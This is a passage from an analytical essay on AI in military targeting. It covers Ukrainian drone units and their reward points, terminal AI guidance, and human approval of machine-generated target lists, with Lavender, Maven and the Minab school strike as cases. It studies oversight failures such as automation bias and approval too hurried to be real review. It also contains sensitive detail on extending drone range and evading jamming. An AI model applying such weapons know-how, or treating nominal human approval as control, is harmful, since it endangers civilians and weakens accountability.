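Most drone crews belong to brigades, which fight under corps commanders. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces, also send their own crews to work for those corps. According to Gusiev, in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, said in early 2026 that his forces covered less than a third of the 1,200-kilometre front and that each corps commander had hundreds of other crews.

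Units get drones through central supply and through Brave1 Market, a government website where they spend points they have earned. They can browse more than 1,600 products, order directly from the makers and leave reviews, and the defence ministry pays, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. In the market's first year, units ordered equipment worth $1 billion, and more than 400 of them received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic systems (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). The army used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. At that rate, the market supplied at most about a fifth of the drones the army used in a year.

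Manufacturers usually fit the AI guidance. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy announced that its Vyriy-10, already among the most common drones at the front, would come with a guidance module from another company, The Fourth Law, as standard (Litnarovych, *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*). A brigade that orders this drone gets the module whether or not it wants AI. Companies build small recognition models that run on cheap chips and retrain them quickly, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. But Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, lets soldiers decide whether to use the guidance on each mission, the news site RBC-Ukraine reported. A crew can therefore leave the function off, though it has little control over what the software is trained to recognise.

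Soldiers make many other changes themselves. One of the 38 people Molloy interviewed said that an ordinary Mavic quadcopter flies about three kilometres, but with altered antennas and signal boosters his unit could send one 15 kilometres out and back if nobody jammed it. Another described a year in which circuit boards, software and radio frequencies were replaced with new ones. In 2023 most small attack drones used two main control frequencies. By 2025 the frequencies were spread between roughly 300 and 1,200 megahertz, so the Russians had to jam a much wider range.

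Most of these alterations strengthen human control by keeping the pilot in contact with the drone. But they can also expand a unit's power to use force. If a headquarters lets a crew attack vehicles on its own judgement because its drone can reach only three kilometres, a better antenna that extends the range to fifteen kilometres lets the crew attack much farther away under the same order.

Corps commanders have the most formal influence over targets. Brovdi said that his crews work in the corps commanders' interests and that the commanders all ask for strikes on Russian infantry. Crews also have discretion. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer in the 59th brigade, recalled that in 2023 his brigade sent attack drones to a sector of five to seven square kilometres, where the pilots hunted for supply vehicles. Under a different arrangement, which Ukrainian officials call "Uber targeting",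 a reconnaissance team drops a pin on a digital map and a drone crew from another unit attacks that spot, relying on the team's identification of the target.

Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, records the coordinates, time and crew number for each strike. The Ministry of Defence uses the verified videos to plan and to train AI (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied*, 2026). *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that targeting models inside Delta are already trained on battlefield data. British companies have had access to such data for developing drones since September 2026, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

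The targets crews choose now may therefore affect later software. If crews mostly film infantry close to the front, developers will have plenty of examples of those soldiers and fewer of command posts hidden in barns 30 kilometres back.

### From lock-on to impact

Jamming is the main reason for putting guidance on the drone itself. Michael Carey's essay *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) cites Brovdi's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line in which drones make movement close to suicidal, as well as estimates of 15 to 20 kilometres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) puts the whole no-man's-land at 18 to 24 miles (29 to 39 kilometres) across, which would match the lower estimate if that estimate counts each side separately.

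In a typical attack, the pilot flies the drone towards the target while watching its video, and marks the target once it is large enough on the screen. The software then compares each new image with the last to find the marked object, and adjusts the motors to keep the drone heading for it. Soldiers call this last stage terminal guidance. Near the target, the jamming gets stronger and the video breaks up. A drone without guidance would probably miss or crash at that point, but a guided one carries on and hits whatever the software is still following.

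As in the river example, the pilot has chosen the target and decided to attack it, and nobody can call off the attack once the link fails. The software takes over from the pilot, steering the drone and checking whether the object in each new image is still the one the pilot marked. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, a car could pull in front of the target or a soldier could drop his rifle.

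The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an April 2026 strike in which a Russian soldier noticed a drone at the last moment, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The pilot was receiving live video of this. The account doesn't establish whether the man was trying to surrender, but a pilot whose video link had broken would not have seen his hands.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* recommended their modules for purchase.

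Two hits out of three is a low standard, since a module that hits its target only half the time has an even chance of passing. The published criteria cover only hits and do not mention decoys, civilian traffic or a vehicle that disappears behind a building. A commander could learn from this test that the modules can follow a vehicle, but not how often they would switch to the wrong one.

Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and the test, according to the ministry. It did not give the starting number or the share of drones that carry the modules, so AI-guided drones could still be a small minority. The main alternative is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable and so has no radio link to jam. These made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

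Carey's claim that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead" applies less well to the National Guard, where most drones are now fibre-optic, a type he acknowledges is an exception. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. Carey's case is stronger where there are too many drones for anyone to review each attack properly, and there he wants commanders to tie a weapon's autonomy to areas on a map.

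A pilot generally steers one small attack drone at a time. Ukraine wants fewer operators to supervise more aircraft, but Carey gives no current ratio. Interceptor drones show where this could lead. In June 2026 Ukraine reported that one had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 per cent of the process from launch to destruction automated and one click left to the operator (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*, 2026). That percentage is little help in judging whether the operator or the software made the most important choice, which depends on whether the click approved a particular target or only started the machine. The stakes are also lower than in attacks on ground targets, since a Shahed has nobody on board.

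Some drones do more than terminal guidance. One specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that an operator can guide a drone to the target area and, if contact fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. In that case, the drone chooses the particular object to attack. The specialist warned that an error on a long flight could endanger Ukraine's own troops or civilians, and expected operators to remain necessary for years.

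### Points for hits

The government started its points scheme, the Army of Drones Bonus, in August 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since become defence minister, ran it as minister for digital transformation, a post outside the military chain of command. The cabinet agrees on the value of each target, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025).

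The values in the table come from the BBC, The Guardian and *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025). The later figure for tanks comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), whose writer visited a drone battalion that August.

| Result | Points up to July 2025 | Points, August to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 2, later 6 | 12 |
| Infantryman wounded | — | 8 |
| Drone pilot killed | — | 25 |
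| Drone pilot wounded | — | 15 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | about ten times a kill | 120 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 8 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | — |

In July 2025 a drone unit earned about as much for a tank as for seven infantrymen. By autumn it earned less for a tank than for one infantryman, assuming the tank's value had not changed since August. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, attributes the shift to conditions on the battlefield, where the Russians had pulled back their vehicles and were sending small groups forward on foot. The high reward for prisoners, whom Ukraine can exchange for its own, also gives crews a reason to accept a surrender. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* cites the scheme as evidence that obeying the laws of war can make a force more effective.

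The point values are now classified, though the ministry still announces some changes. In March 2026 it added a bonus for new ways of using drones, and in April it made a drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. The ratio in the 2025 list was already close to that, so outsiders cannot tell how much changed. On 4 December 2026 the ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered Geran drone as for an ordinary Shahed.

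National Guard units had earned more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, by November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), which makes a point worth roughly $115. At the 2025 values, killing an infantryman would earn a unit nearly $1,400 in equipment, enough for several small attack drones. The National Guard belongs to the interior ministry, so the defence ministry is steering another ministry's units.

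### Proving a hit

A claim needs at least two videos, normally one from the attacking drone and another from a drone filming the result. Analysts in Kyiv check thousands of claims a day and decide whether a target was hit or destroyed.

Brovdi said the verifiers rejected 40 per cent of some units' claims in April 2026 (dev.ua, *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*). He set up an audit team at his command posts to examine claims before they go to Kyiv. Neighbouring units also check one another's claims. When one brigade reported the most destroyed targets for December 2024, ahead of Ukraine's best-known drone units, others fighting in the same area questioned the figure (*Destruction rating*).

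Brovdi also estimates that a fifth of real hits cannot be confirmed, for example when a drone destroys a building with soldiers inside. A pilot told NV that his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles, but that one of the two videos is often missing. A crew that wants points therefore has a reason to prefer targets in the open, within view of a second drone.

Video used to verify a strike can prove that the crew destroyed a truck, but not that they were allowed to attack it. Headquarters could check whether they had permission by comparing Delta's record of the strike with the orders in force at the time.

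### Do the points distort the choice of targets?

Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in the 59th brigade until summer 2025, argued in early 2026 that the points had given units false incentives. He said they encouraged units to kill infantry at the front line, which looks impressive on video, while the supply routes 10 to 40 kilometres behind it went largely untouched. Russian drone units such as Rubicon were meanwhile attacking Ukrainian vehicles, communications and drone crews at that depth.

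An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if every pilot is conscientious. Suppose a drone has a one-in-two chance of killing a nearby infantryman, for 12 points, and a one-in-ten chance of reaching a supply truck far behind the line. Attacking the infantryman earns six points on average. Attacking the truck would match that only if the truck were worth 60 points, however badly the corps needs it destroyed.

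Brovdi accepts that the strikes are shallow. His forces hit targets at an average depth of 1.44 kilometres, and infantry made up 39 per cent of their targets rather than the planned 30. But he blames the corps commanders' requests and a shortage of crews, and he wants to triple the number of crews. Karpyuk agrees with O'Leary about the value of deeper strikes but adds that Russian jamming on the two most common video frequencies stops most Ukrainian attack drones from reaching deeper targets.

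These explanations are compatible, so the effect of the points is hard to isolate. Ukrainian officials attributed a doubling of Russian casualties between October 2024 and September 2025 partly to higher rewards for hitting infantry. But in the last month of that period, the number of units in the competition also rose from 95 to 400, and the Russians were sending more men forward on foot.

In January 2026 the ministry planned to make points depend on the range of the strike, apparently to address the problem of depth, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. By June, Sinead Baker of Business Insider was reporting that rewards encouraged crews to go after harder targets, some more than 100 kilometres behind the front (reposted by Low, 2026). If so, the centre can correct a bad incentive within months once it notices it.

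Soldiers have other complaints. One told the BBC that units waste time claiming each other's hits and attack vehicles that are already disabled. Others told dev.ua that units share less information now that they compete. This secrecy could do more damage than a wasted drone, because a crew that keeps a target to itself may let it escape.

The fivefold reward for jet-powered drones will be a useful test of how points affect crews' choice of targets. A crew that considers only points should chase a jet-powered drone whenever its chance of success is more than a fifth of its chance against an ordinary Shahed, even though the Shahed it ignores may hit an apartment block.

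### Open delegation or de facto autonomy?

Buying equipment is fairly clearly a case of delegated control on published terms, because the government invited units to choose their own drones, built the website and pays the makers. The same applies to the choice of whether to switch on AI guidance. Local alterations are harder to classify because soldiers may or may not have permission to make them, but the alterations do not in themselves determine whom the unit attacks.

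The points give crews a second source of direction on targets, alongside the corps commander's orders. The commander can order a crew to watch a quiet road even if the ministry awards no points for it. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told The Guardian that his crews sometimes receive orders to destroy low-scoring targets, and that the task comes before the points. Another commander said that competition stops when the Russians launch an offensive. If they are right, the points influence only the choices that orders leave open, and control is split between the ministry, which sets rewards, and the corps, which gives orders.

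Both men have an interest in saying so. The complaints about hoarded information and repeated hits suggest that some units pursue points in ways their commanders would not want. This is not de facto autonomy if the crew was allowed to attack the target it chose. It would be if a crew passed over a target it had orders to attack, or struck one that needed someone else's approval without that approval. None of these critics describes such a case. If Delta shows that a unit's targets change the week the ministry changes the points, while the corps commander's orders stay the same, the ministry is directing that unit more than the corps is.

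With the guidance software, the question of whether a drone has delegated or de facto autonomy arises mainly when it loses contact and picks its own target. The autonomy is delegated if the orders allow the drone to search that area, and de facto if they require a pilot to choose each target.

Russia appears to rely more on direction from above, though the evidence is thinner. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan notes that Russia, like Ukraine, has created a service-level drone organisation. Through Rubicon, it also has specialised units that hunt Ukrainian crews and supplies. In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced that one group of forces was finishing combat tests of a new digital command system and that every group in Ukraine would have it by September, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 4, 2026* (2026). A common system imposed from Moscow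 could give headquarters a fuller view of each strike, but it would not by itself determine whether a Russian pilot has to ask before attacking. Ukrainian intelligence also suspects that Russia is developing its own points scheme.

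## Approval without judgement: when the machine's choice stands

A Ukrainian drone pilot usually looks at one target at a time, while an officer at a large headquarters may have to approve hundreds in a shift, most of them proposed by a program. The right to refuse a target means little if the officer lacks the time, the information or a workable way to use it. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

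### Thirty minutes or 288 seconds

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and a proper check of one target takes thirty minutes. Together they can check 160 targets a day. If a new program sends them 1,000 a day, they have a little under five minutes for each.

| Proposals per day (invented numbers) | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 160 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 288 seconds |
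| 5,000 | about 58 seconds |
| 14,400 | 20 seconds |

The headquarters would need 63 reviewers to give all 1,000 proposals the full half hour, 53 more than it has. An army that bought the software to save staff is unlikely to hire that many people to check it.

Wrong approvals increase faster than the number of proposals when reviewers have less time for each one. Suppose 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, a thirty-minute check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, and a five-minute check catches 30 per cent. With 160 proposals a day and thirty-minute checks, about three are wrong and reviewers approve an average of 0.64 wrong proposals. With 1,000 proposals a day and five-minute checks, 20 are wrong and reviewers approve 14. The number of proposals rises about sixfold, and the number of wrong approvals about twenty-two-fold.

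The reviewers could divide their time unevenly. Looking at each of the 1,000 targets for one minute would take under 17 hours and leave enough time to check 126 doubtful ones fully. This works if reviewers can recognize a doubtful target within a minute. They would probably question a blurred vehicle, but they might not question a school that the database lists as a naval building, because its record looks complete.

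The calculation counts only the minutes reviewers spend on a target on the day. This can understate the scrutiny a fixed target has had, because analysts may have studied it for months beforehand.

### Why agreeing is easier than refusing

Even a reviewer with plenty of time sees only what the program has put on the list. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the U.S. National Defense University argue that early AI tools for intelligence work have already narrowed the options people think they have before any human review starts, though they give no measurements. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform, draw up target lists by type, such as radar stations. A reviewer can remove a radar station from such a list, but cannot tell from the list that a better target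 is missing or that the commander would do better to wait a day.

The reasons for a proposal may also be hidden. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target (GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026)). We can't tell from this anecdote how many of those targets were wrong. He may have had good reason to trust the machine, since a long run of sound suggestions makes it reasonable to expect another, but such a run also gives a reviewer no practice at spotting a bad one.

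Refusing a target usually burdens the reviewer more than approving it. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a twenty-minute written explanation, then at 288 seconds per target a single refusal takes the time allotted to four others. Refusing can also carry a greater risk of blame. If an officer spares a missile battery and it kills soldiers the next day, the refusal is on file, whereas nobody may ever investigate a wrongly approved strike on a building deep in enemy territory. In an army that punishes officers for civilian deaths, reviewers may instead refuse too often.

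How a command measures success can also discourage it from refusing targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that militaries currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If a command judges itself by the number of targets it generates, every refusal makes it look worse.

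### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot missile batteries twice destroyed an allied aircraft. In both cases they had one object on the screen, not a long queue of targets, but very little time.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) put much of the blame on the Patriot's settings. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the investigators thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's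 communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked a fuller picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, they were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats, not on those in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They followed the system's classification and fired in self-defence. They had the right to refuse, but nothing on the screen or in their training gave them a reason to.

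On 2 April a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recounts that the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was set to fire automatically, but its launchers were on standby. When the order came to bring them to "ready" in case they were needed, the system fired. American doctrine separates the right to prepare an attack from the right to carry it out, but with these settings an order to prepare was enough to trigger a launch.

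Scharre later wrote that humans were "in the loop" in both cases, and that automation contributed to their not understanding how the system worked (CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026)). The phrase overstates the person's role in the second case because, by his earlier account, the person who took the last step before the launch was not deciding to shoot.

In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a defence against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real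 ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

After the second shootdown, according to Scharre, the American military in effect took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used Gospel, Lavender and other AI-assisted targeting systems for years, as The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* notes. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

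Gospel removed a bottleneck in the Israeli army's production of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. The army has said that Gospel makes recommendations and that a human analyst must also identify the target.

The most detailed claims about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972. They said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The army gave sweeping approval for using the lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before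 a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

At that speed, one person working eight-hour shifts could review all 37,000 names in 26 days. At thirty minutes per name, the ten reviewers in the invented headquarters would need about 231 days. The sample check is useful because it gives commanders a rough error rate for the list. But if a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list would not belong there, and a check on a target's sex would miss nearly every man among them.

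The officers also told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In a separate investigation, The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, and that a limit above ten had been rare in earlier wars. Within about a month, according to the newspaper, the army again required senior approval for some of these strikes.

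The Israeli army disputes the account of Lavender. It told +972 that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal and military criteria. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but that its methods complied with the law.

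In its reply, the army described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. If orders required an independent examination and analysts spent 20 seconds on each name, Lavender had de facto autonomy over which people the army attacked. If commanders knew about the 20 seconds and accepted the whole list, as "sweeping approval" suggests, they had delegated the choice to Lavender.

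### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, gathers satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. A user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), up from about 20,000 in May 2025.

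With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before. According to The Washington Institute, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That falls within CSIS's estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign settled down, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

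The staffing figure people usually quote comes from exercises rather than this war. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Over an eight-hour shift, 2,000 people could spend 16 hours of work on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend less than ten minutes on each, including all checks. Central Command (Centcom) had longer than one shift to prepare its opening strikes, so the comparison shows the direction of change better than it describes what happened on 28 February.

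Accounts differ on how much Anthropic's Claude contributed to choosing targets. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Maven, combined with Claude, proposed hundreds of targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly and mainly helped the operator work with Maven's other parts. The difference matters less to an approving officer than to Anthropic, because Maven generated the targets in both accounts.

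Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and that AI turned work that had taken hours or days into seconds (DefenseScoop). Pentagon policy also requires people to select all targets. The Pentagon has not published which ranks could approve which strikes in Iran. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, but they were describing its policy in general. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported one such change in 2025, which gave commanders more freedom to approve strikes outside conventional battlefields. Neither report establishes who approved targets on the first day of this war.

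### The strike on the school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but in October its officials planned to hold back the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about AI's role therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News, whose stories the Los Angeles Times carried.

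The false label was much older than the war. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls and a soccer pitch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Intelligence staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

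In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials described AI's role in the strike. They said staff entered the school site into Maven with its old label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials were unsure why the personnel expected this.

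Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

On the evidence so far, people approved a target whose label was years out of date, and some of them relied on the software for a check it did not make. This evidence does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. The officials have not said publicly who approved the strike, how long that person looked at it, or whether Claude played any part.

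Other checks were missing too. American commands used to have civilian-harm specialists who, for example, watched people going in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school (Fadel and Bowman 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Hegseth had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and one might not have caught the error. American doctrine also offers optional vetting, a second look at the intelligence behind a target. Centcom did vet targets before the war, so either it did not vet the school or the vetting missed the change.

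In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli blames speed for the strike, arguing that squeezing the targeting process into seconds removed the time in which someone would have checked how old the data was. He contrasts the strike with the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had matched every weapon to its target beforehand. He concedes that a few sites watched for years are easier to hit correctly than a list of thousands, and that outdated information caused wrong strikes long before AI, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

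His argument is only partly convincing for Minab, because the false label had already passed several reviews in years when nobody was in a hurry. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent picture or ask what other analysts had written. He is more convincing when he says that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. He also raises a problem for coalitions. Allied commanders have traditionally held a "red card", the right to keep their forces out of a strike that breaks their national rules, and they cannot use it without a chance to see the target and the evidence first.

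### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. In experiments, researchers can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice and consult other sources. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial can't show how much worse untrained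 doctors would have done.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to targeting. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. About 70 per cent of their first answers were right, but only about 50 per cent of their final ones. The pictures went by too quickly for anyone to be sure of them, so the result applies most directly to reviewers who are short of time and unsure of what they saw.

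Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had earlier run a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm, described as more or less competent, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the pattern may differ for trained officers.

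Teaching officers more about AI, as that curve suggests, may not be enough. The doctors in the later trial in Pakistan had been taught about it, and the planted errors still misled them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn and two colleagues, examines the role of organisations by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It attributes part of the difference between the two systems' records to how each service trained its crews and how much it left to automatic modes. The comparison is historical, not experimental, but it fits the Defense Science Board's finding that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

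### When software improves the decision

Supporters of Maven can use the same capacity calculation to argue that such tools give reviewers more time to analyse each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that holds for the ten reviewers, their 80 hours include only 2.4 hours of analysis, or 54 seconds for each of the 160 targets. If a program did all the collecting, they could spend all 80 hours on analysis, and even 1,000 targets would get 288 seconds each, about five times as much as before.

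This strong reply supports CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But collecting data by hand also helps analysts notice problems. Someone who fetches a satellite image from one system and a report from another may see that the image is seven years old or that it conflicts with the report. When the two arrive merged under one label, the analyst will miss the image's age and the conflict unless the program shows them.

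Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably better at judging when to ignore advice about it. A reviewer who could not tell a school from a barracks unaided would be a weak check on software that confused the two.

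A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women shows how well software and radiologists can share work. The software scored each X-ray, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In standard practice, two radiologists read every image. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the new method detected 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, with hardly any rise in false alarms. The software directed radiologists' attention to the hard cases, and later tests showed whether a suspected cancer was real. Targeting staff seldom get such clear answers, because investigators may never visit a building after a strike.

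Software can also check for reasons not to strike. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, a check that might have flagged the school for a person to review. But a program that relied on the same outdated database would have confirmed the mistake, as would a second approver who relied on it.

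Other uses of AI help people without proposing targets. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it takes to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Nobody has to approve a strike based on such a warning, and a false one usually causes only a detour.

Better detection alone is a weaker argument. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that a survivor said he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim. Finding the vehicle did not establish who was in it. Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence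 that it reduced civilian harm. Washington had loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Maven arrived, so the software's effect is hard to isolate.

Much depends on how an army uses the time it saves. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon gained the ability to strike many more targets and cut its civilian-harm specialists from more than 150 to about two dozen. Admirals and generals pressed for more specialists, and by late August 2026 the Pentagon was considering an increase to about 70, which Hegseth had not yet approved.

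## Is local discretion or central control the greater danger?

The Iranian crew that shot down an airliner near Tehran fired without its headquarters. The strike on the school in Minab, by contrast, came from a target list that headquarters had approved. Someone who fears a repeat of the airliner case will want tighter control from above, but the school is a reason to distrust that remedy. The case for worrying mainly about local units runs as follows:

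1. AI lets a small unit do more harm.
2. Delegation and split control give such units effective control of their weapons.
3. Superiors often cannot see or correct what a unit does in time.
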